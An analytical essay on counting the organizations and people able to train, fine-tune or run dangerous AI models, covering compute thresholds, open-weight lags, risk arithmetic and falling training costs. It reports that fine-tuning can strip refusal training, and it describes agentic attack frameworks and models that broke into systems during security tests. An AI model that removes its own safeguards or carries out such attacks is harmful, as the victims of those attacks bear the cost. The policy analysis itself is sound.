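# Counting the actors who can train or deploy dangerous AI systems

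## What is being counted: training, modifying and running AI models

The actors counted here are the organizations and people who could train, modify or run an AI model capable of serious harm, such as one that helps a non-expert build a biological weapon or breaks into computer networks on its own. No government has a figure for this. The number ranges from a handful of companies to anyone with a good gaming computer, depending on what the actor must be able to do and how capable the model must be.

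### How people make, alter and use a model

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. Training sets those numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe it as a loop in which the model processes a large amount of data and the parameters adapt. A language model usually starts with the simple task of predicting the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next batch slightly better. The developer ends up with a file of weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap external hard drive.

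Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into this work. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole training process. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older but common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or a database treats a model differently. Reaching that threshold would take about 53,000 A100s for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because real training runs fall short of a chip's rated speed.

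Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in *Our latest work* that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the chips alone for even the smallest cluster in that range cost hundreds of millions. It also puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, which presumably covers serving customers as well as training. Barnett describes the researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as a fairly small population, small enough that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program unnoticed. Data has been a weaker barrier. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many of the most capable models of that time relied on simple techniques and freely available data.

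Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are from 2024 and may understate how much compute leading developers now use in the later stages of training. An outsider with one narrow purpose can use far less than 1%. In March 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, Stanford University researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model for under $600 in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run, including fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that developers give models to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often do this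 easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to produce outputs. It requires the weights, standard software and enough chips to hold the weights in memory, but no training data or research talent. Barnett estimates that a frontier model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. In AISI's study, models attempted a long simulated attack on a corporate network, processing up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

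So the number of possible actors grows at each step, because the most expensive ingredient, the trained weights, can be reused. Anyone who fine-tunes or runs a model benefits from the compute, data and expertise that went into its weights without having to supply them again. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that far more actors have the resources to misuse a frontier model than to create one.

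All of this depends on getting the weights. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can freely modify and fine-tune such a model, and that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared the weights but withheld other components, such as the training data. The weights are what matter for counting, since nobody needs the training data to run or fine-tune the model. Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated actors can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

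### Who counts as an able actor

An able actor is an organization or person who could train, modify or run a model of a stated capability within a stated time, whether or not they intend to. The phrase yields no number until someone fills in the activity, the capability and the time. Anyone who can train a model of a given strength can also fine-tune and run it, so for any fixed capability and time

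N(train) ≤ N(modify) ≤ N(run),

where N is the number of able actors. N shrinks as the required capability rises and grows as the time allowed gets longer. Two estimates can differ a thousandfold without contradicting each other.

"Could" means that the actor has, or can obtain in the time allowed, everything the activity requires. A company is still able if its government or a model's licence forbids the use. Intent doesn't matter either, so a hospital that runs a strong open-weight model to summarize patient records is an able actor if the same model could help someone plan a cyberattack. Heim and Koessler treat the number, capacity and willingness of malicious users as separate parts of the threat. A count of able actors measures only capacity, so it is an upper bound on the number of dangerous actors and a poor estimate of it. The number of actors that actually carry out an activity is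 smaller than the number that could. Public lists of AI models record what somebody trained and announced, so they omit organizations that have the chips and staff to train a large model but have chosen to use them for something else.

Customers of closed models are a borderline group. They get the model's outputs, and some developers let them fine-tune it, but the developer runs the model and can watch for misuse, add safeguards, ban the account or withdraw the model. AISI lists these as the powers developers lose once weights are public. It makes sense to leave such customers out of the count and treat them as people served by an actor who is counted. Including them would add everyone with a chatbot account and obscure the distinction the count is meant to draw.

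"Who could do this today?" and "who could do it within a year?" have very different answers, at least for running models. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall capability since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If lags of this size persist, a capability that only a few companies can run today will, in well under a year, be available to anyone with a few rented servers. This is uncertain because it requires developers to keep publishing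 their best weights. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps in cyber skill that it saw in two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Using a one-year window changes the count less for training. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, so the window includes well-funded groups that are already close but leaves out most others.

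### Three ways to say which models are dangerous

The count also depends on how capable a model must be to qualify as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues include models that could let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, spread highly persuasive disinformation or evade human control, but they concede that it is unclear where to set the threshold. Barnett uses a broad definition that covers any model that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified into either kind.

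The simplest threshold is an amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler favor it because compute is easy to calculate, can be estimated before training starts, can be checked by outsiders such as cloud companies, and correlates with capability. They also call it a crude proxy and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, followed by tests. Some of its faults directly affect a count of actors. The same amount of compute buys a more capable model each year as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually misses dangerous models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute" as a way to allow for gains in algorithmic efficiency, but Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to measure than raw compute. Someone can also download a model that is below the threshold and train it further until it crosses. Finally, thresholds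 in current rules apply only to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared these rules and found that none addresses inference, so a count based on them would leave out actors who only run models.

A second approach tests what the model can do. AISI uses 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience, along with simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these networks involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI measures, among other things, how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on this test and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. A threshold based on such scores tracks danger far more closely than one based on compute. But the model has to exist before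 anyone can test it, each test covers one kind of harm, and the score depends on the tester's effort. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models.

The remaining option is to define a model as dangerous by how it compares with the current best. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared this approach with fixed compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for training, divided it among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold. The table gives their median forecasts.

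| Definition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (running total) | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (running total) | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model (new models each year) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The comparison is a little unfair because running totals can only go up, while the last row starts afresh every year. But the yearly additions also grow, with the medians above 10^25 FLOP implying 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Much of the last row's flatness comes from how the forecast works. Kumar and Manning let total compute grow but draw the largest model's share of it from the same range every year, so the number of models near the top is unlikely to change much. The historical record is better evidence of the contrast. In the data they used, the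 number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 9 in 2021, 29 in 2022 and 54 in 2023, while the number released within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in those years.

A relative line suits a regulator with limited staff because it keeps the caseload manageable. As a measure of danger it is flawed, because GLM-5.2 will drop out of the relative count as better models appear, even though every copy of it will work exactly as before. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a variant based on safety, which covers only models expected to outperform the strongest ones already shown to be harmless. This measures danger more closely, but they note that a new model may beat the old one because of a better algorithm or better data, and it is hard to tell beforehand which differences matter.

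A count of the actors who could do serious harm should use a fixed level of tested capability, with compute as a substitute where nobody has run the tests. If defenders patch the flaws that today's models can exploit, models of that strength become less dangerous and the threshold can reasonably rise. It should rise because defences have improved, not because someone has built a stronger model. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts a "Big Compute" picture of a few developers using large, trackable clusters and a "Proliferation" picture of small, hidden and openly shared models. A threshold set relative to the strongest models can make the "Big Compute" picture look permanent even as the "Proliferation" picture becomes more accurate.

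### What to count as one

A count also needs a unit, and the choice of unit affects which actors are included. For example, GLM-5.2 is one model from one developer, a publicly listed company. To test it, CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers. CAISI was therefore an actor able to run the model, but a list of models or developers would not include it, and a list of chip owners would include the cloud company instead.

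Models are the easiest unit to count but the worst guide to the number of actors, because one developer may release several in a year and thousands of other people may run each of them. Counting developers comes closer but leaves out everyone who only modifies or runs models. Legal entities suit a regulator, who needs a party to contact, but they can multiply or merge for tax reasons unrelated to AI. Data centers are visible and hard to move, and Barnett notes that relatively few large ones hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips by performance, but a single data center may serve many tenants. Counting user accounts can overstate or understate the number of actors, since one person can open ten accounts and a company's entire staff can share one.

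The unit that fits the definition is a person, or a group with one chain of command, that can decide to train, modify or run a model and carry out that decision. Counts of other units can be used to estimate the number of these actors, but each unit needs its own conversion, and errors in the conversion can easily be larger than errors in the original count.

### Hard cases

A company that rents all its chips counts as able to train or run a model, because it can direct the chips just as an owner can. As far as the evaluation report shows, CAISI used no chips of its own in its evaluation, yet it was able to run the model. Renting makes the ability conditional, because the cloud company can end the contract. It also makes the time limit important. A few chips are available within the day, but a new customer who wants ten thousand may have to negotiate for months. Such a company might be able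 to run a strong model today but to train one only within a year.

A foreign-owned subsidiary and its parent count as one actor if the parent decides what the subsidiary does. The subsidiary counts as a separate actor if it has its own copy of the weights, staff and access to chips, so that it could carry on after a break with headquarters. The host country has good reason to include the subsidiary in its national count in either case, so adding up national counts means counting some groups twice.

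A university department with 32 A100 chips could run a leading open-weight model and probably modify it, but could not train one. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that papers commonly report using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 chips, most often A100s. At full rated speed, 32 of them would need about 32 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, too long for training a model at that threshold to be useful. Fine-tuning with 1% of that compute would take about four months. Running a model is easier still. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, 13 chips would hold a terabyte of weights, and the rest would leave room for the working memory that the model also needs. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) discusses hosting open-weight models on institutional hardware and estimates that these models are six months to a year behind the leading closed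 ones.

A person with downloaded weights on a home computer can run some models, so whether they belong in the count depends entirely on the stated capability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. The largest open-weight models are too big for such a machine, at roughly thirty times the card's memory. But a person who knows how to rent a server by the hour can use one to run models that their home computer can't.

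A thief who holds stolen weights is the clearest case of ability without permission. The thief avoids the whole cost of training the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Something similar happened in early 2023, when Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A thief counts as soon as they have the weights. People who might steal weights but have not done so are better left out of today's figure, because including them would mean guessing how secure every developer is. Removing a thief from the count is harder than adding one, because even an owner who has destroyed every copy of the weights may be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

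A state that could build a training program in a year is left out of the count of those able to train today but included in the count for a year from now. It may already own the chips, perhaps in military data centers closed to inspectors, and lack only the decision to start and the people to do the work. Barnett raises the possibility that governments expecting a ban would stockpile chips in advance, which would put them in this position. Running models requires no such wait, because almost any state can download an open-weight model and find a few servers for it today.

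## Why the number of able actors matters for risk

The usual reason for wanting a count of able actors is that each of them adds a small chance of disaster, and many small chances make a large one. The argument needs three premises:

- In any given year, some fraction of able actors will misuse a model or have a serious accident with one.
- These events are at least partly independent, so one actor's restraint does nothing to prevent another's mistake.
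- Defences do not grow as fast as the number of actors.

If all three hold, more able actors means more risk. None is certain, and how much the risk rises depends on quantities nobody has measured.

### The arithmetic of many small chances

Suppose that N actors each have the same chance p of causing a serious incident in a year, and that their chances are independent. One actor gets through the year without an incident with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one incident is therefore

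P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses p = 1 in 10,000. The figures are illustrative, since no evidence favors that value of p over one ten times higher or lower.

| Able actors (N) | Chance of at least one incident in a year | Expected incidents in a year (Np) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 200,000 | nearly 100% | 20 |

If N is the number of actors and p is each actor's annual chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in a year, P, is close to Np while Np is small. Risk therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. A regulator who knew of 20 actors when there were 2,000 would underestimate the annual risk by a factor of about 90. With 200,000 actors, an incident is almost certain, so the expected number of incidents is more useful than P. A tenfold error in p matters about as much as a tenfold error in N, and p is harder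 to observe.

### A model of cyber risk that includes the number of attackers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, replaced the single chance p with factors that experts can estimate separately:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Because the factors multiply, doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected harm if nothing else changes. The study, published in December 2025, contains nine models of this kind, covering attackers from amateurs who send fraudulent invoices to state agencies that steal weapons designs. Each model starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve security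 test problems of a given difficulty.

Their worked example concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt data. In the baseline, 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, so the expected total is $102 million a year.

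The figure of 10 groups comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups targeted companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups still left got in through software flaws. Their range is 1 to 40 groups, which would put annual harm between about $10 million and $410 million if the other factors were held fixed.

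To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Because each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, they covered only the ransomware model for smaller companies. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

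The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged more as the assumed AI ability rose. Claude also estimated the number of groups in the ransomware case. Its most likely value rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the AI of October 2025, and to about 18 with an AI that could solve the hardest test problems. The 90% ranges, roughly 4 to 58 and 5 to 64, are too wide to separate the two cases. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm.

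Experts' views on whether AI would add attackers depended on what they thought keeps people out of ransomware today. Some thought the hardest barrier was getting accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, for years a leading ransomware operation, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. An unknown group also lacks the reputation that would make its threats credible. Others expected newcomers to skip affiliation and reuse old, publicly available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Another suggestion was that existing groups would switch to this kind of attack. If so, the number of attackers in the model would rise without any increase in the number of criminal groups.

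The study counts attackers, but many able actors would never attack. Converting one number to the other requires the share of able actors who are willing to attack, which Murray and colleagues did not estimate. They also left out any response by defenders, because they reasoned that attackers probably adopt AI faster, so their results cannot support the premise about defences. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. No single factor consistently drove the change in harm across the nine models, so AI affects more than the number of attackers.

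### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the ransomware model, one more group means somewhat more of an existing crime. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies so destructive that a handful of users could devastate civilization. He imagined a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his scenario, secrecy fails because other physicists make the same discovery, a ban on the materials comes too late, and people destroy cities for money, for revenge or out of curiosity. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

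Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He does not argue that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

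The number of able actors matters most for Bostrom's "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual (people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves) makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage one incident does, the fewer people need to be capable of causing it, so a more destructive technology can pose this risk even if it is harder to use. Another of his types involves weapons that reward whichever side strikes first. That danger comes from a few governments, so counting small actors would help little in estimating it.

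Open-weight AI models have no equivalent of enriched uranium, but causing harm with them may still require something scarce, such as laboratory skill. The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader doubt in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People often warn that small groups can do ever more damage through means such as guns, germs and computer hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom's narrower claim about technologies that do not exist yet, for which there can be no data.

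### The unilateralist's curse

Having more able actors can cause harm even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if the most optimistic member wrongly estimates its value as positive, even if every other member judges it correctly.

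In the model, each member's estimate equals the true value V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, the probability that a member wrongly favors acting is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N members does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken action is then about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty.

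If ten developers have equally capable models and nine decide that publishing the weights is too dangerous, the tenth can still publish its own. The number of developers able to publish is small, but it can determine whether a potentially very large number of people can run such a model.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which members of a group talk to each other, defer to a vote or existing rules, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. Members have to know or guess how many others could act to set this threshold, so developers would need a count as much as regulators do.

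Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history gives this remedy only weak support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have kept quiet. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this weak historical support its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable, and that the curse may have been a useful corrective in past societies because they strongly discouraged independent action. In their model, a larger group does no harm when the action is good, because someone will almost certainly take it. The argument therefore applies to releases that are dangerous on balance, and developers disagree about which releases those are.

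### Where the argument is weak

Intent to do harm may be rare, and being able to do harm does not make people want to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. If most new able actors are hospitals, software companies and hobbyists, the average p falls as N rises, and risk grows more slowly than in the table. But the average p could also rise, because the first organizations able to train or run a strong model tend to be large companies with a lot to lose, and later ones may be less careful.

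Accidents require no bad intent, and even careful organizations have them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four developers (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the break-ins relied on simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

Similar incidents at four companies within a few months also suggest that failures can share a cause. Thousands of actors may run copies of one model with the same flaw, or use the same faulty software around it. Suppose that 2,000 actors fall into 20 groups of 100, and that everyone in a group fails together. The chance of any incident in a year is then 0.2%, compared with 18% if actors fail independently, but each group failure causes 100 incidents at once. The expected number stays at 0.2 a year, because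 dependence between actors does not change Np. The number of actors therefore still matters when failures share a cause, although years with incidents are rarer and much worse.

Something other than AI may also limit attacks, as the dispute over ransomware affiliates illustrates. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, expects attackers to differ mainly in the software they build around a model to carry out the stages of an attack without human help. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk actors do, but an AI agent coordinated those techniques. If few people could build such software, a count of everyone able to run a strong model would greatly overstate the number who could attack with it. Ready-made tools, which were widely available by late 2026, weaken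 this objection.

The hardest problem for a simple count is that a few powerful actors may matter more than many weak ones. Expected harm depends on each actor's chance of causing an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. Ten actors who could each do $10 billion of damage add as much expected harm as 100,000 who could each do $1 million, if every actor is equally likely to cause an incident. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. A useful count should therefore report numbers separately for each level of capability, because a single total would give a state agency and a teenager with a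 rented server equal weight.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

The best recent evidence on whether wider access leads to more attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks on 24 November 2026, dating the increase from September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack. Developers originally wrote these frameworks to test an organization's own security. The attackers combined them with cheap, capable open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

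The NCSC also found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. These findings fit the argument from numbers better than they fit Bostrom's scenario, because old attacks took fewer resources and became more frequent, while the account describes nothing like a new power of mass destruction.

The evidence for a larger number of actors is weaker than it looks. The NCSC described a rise in attacks, which could come from new attackers or from the same ones making more attempts. Anyone who buys access from a reseller is using a closed model that somebody else runs, so they do not count as an able actor. The rise was also very recent. Earlier the same month, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in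 newly discovered vulnerabilities. Capable open models had been available well before September, so access to them does not explain the timing by itself, though the spread of the frameworks may.

Defenders were using AI too. The same article quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The premise that defences lag therefore has expert support for cyberattacks in the near term, but it could stop being true later as defenders catch up.

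### Limiting access or building resilience

One response is to keep the number of able actors small. In the illustrative table, going from 2,000 actors to 20 cuts the annual chance of an incident from 18% to 0.2%. Kembery points out that when few actors build the strongest models, regulators have less to oversee and can leave harmless developers alone. If models are small and openly shared, Kembery suggests controlling who gets access to them, overseeing scattered computing power and improving information security. Bostrom suggests a similar approach in biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

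Limits on the number of able actors work best early. Cutting the number from 200,000 to 100,000 would still leave an expected 10 incidents a year, and nobody can recall weights that developers have already published. Strict limits also carry political risks. Kembery warns that over-regulation could concentrate power in a few hands, and Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stop Type-1 technologies would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

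The alternative is to assume that the number of able actors will grow, and to make each attack less likely to succeed or less damaging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change. In the ransomware model, halving the chance of success from 6.4% to 3.2% halves the expected harm, however many groups there are. The NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses strengthens the case for this approach, because such weaknesses usually have known fixes.

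But applying those fixes is slow. Murray and colleagues cite British government figures suggesting that 10% of devices may remain unpatched four months after a patch comes out. Some other dangers may have no fix. Bostrom notes that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons, and that without one, a world where they were easy to make would stay vulnerable permanently. Resilience is therefore probably better against attacks that defenders understand and can fix, while limiting access is more useful against harms that are very large, hard to defend against and still within the reach of only a few actors.

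## How falling costs enlarge the number of able actors

How soon a dangerous capability spreads beyond a few actors depends largely on how fast its cost falls. The cost of training a model of fixed capability has probably fallen at least threefold a year, and when developers publish a model's weights, others can use it without paying to train it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

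Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware, and compute produces performance at a rate that depends on training methods. If i is the money spent on compute, b the number of operations it buys and p the performance of the finished model, then

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

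AI chips and algorithms both improve over time. The computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Training a model to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. For example, a leading developer, a medium-sized company and a hobbyist might each have a fixed budget that is too small to reach some capability X. After one round of improvements, the leading developer can train a model with X. After another, the company can too, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By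 then, the leading developer can train a model well beyond X on the same budget.

Leaders therefore stay ahead but lose exclusive use of the capabilities they already have. They are likely to encounter new dangers first, which gives them some time to build defences, though that time may not help in every field. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one. Leaders can also lose their advantage when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no improvement.

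This basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits from the same improvements, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leaders have growing budgets and unpublished methods, which widen their advantage, while others can skip the cost of training by using published weights.

### From falling costs to a number of actors

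The model gives a direction of change but no number of actors. To get one, we need to know how many actors have how much to spend. Suppose that budgets follow a power law, so that the number of actors able to spend at least x on training is

N(x) = K x^(−a),

where K is a constant and a describes how quickly the number rises as the required sum falls. If a capability costs c today and its cost falls by a factor g each year, it will cost c/g^t after t years. The number of actors able to afford it is then

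N(t) = K (c/g^t)^(−a) = N(0) × g^(at),

which means that the number of able actors grows by a factor of g^a a year.

If a = 1, ten times as many actors can spend $10 million as can spend $100 million. If costs also fall threefold a year (g = 3), the number of able actors grows from 20 to 60 after one year, 180 after two and 540 after three. The table shows how the result changes with a, keeping the 20 initial actors and g = 3.

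| a | Yearly growth | Able actors after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 100 | 310 |
| 1 | 3× | 540 | 4,900 |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 2,800 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 9× | 15,000 | 1.2 million |

A high value of a means that many organizations have budgets just below the current cost. Counting the organizations that spend at least $100 million on AI, and those that spend at least $10 million, would give an estimate of a for that range. If the second number is ten times the first, a is 1. If it is about 30 times the first, a is about 1.5.

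It is hard to believe that more than a million organizations would train advanced models. A power law that fits large budgets may fail for small ones, and training takes more than money, so the formula is more reliable over two or three years than over five.

The g in the formula must also be measured in money, whereas most studies measure compute. If the compute required falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year (the chip trend up to 2021), the cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Growing budgets have the same effect as falling costs, so if everyone's budget also doubled each year, N would grow by a factor of (2g)^a a year.

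### How fast training gets cheaper

According to Barnett, estimates of how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near the bottom of that range, which imply factors of about three or four. One of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a similar rate in its example of a model that needs 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024.

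Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works.

MIRI picks a level of capability, finds the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, and draws a line through them. The study took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. Averaging the slopes for different capability levels, using subjective weights, implies that the compute required halves every two months. The weights matter because the fall was only 16- to 26-fold a year at three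 levels mentioned in a discussion of the MIRI estimate. Closed models are mostly missing because their developers rarely disclose training compute, though the estimate's author expects this to make the result too low. Epoch AI objects more fundamentally that each such line rests on a handful of models. The same method has sometimes produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

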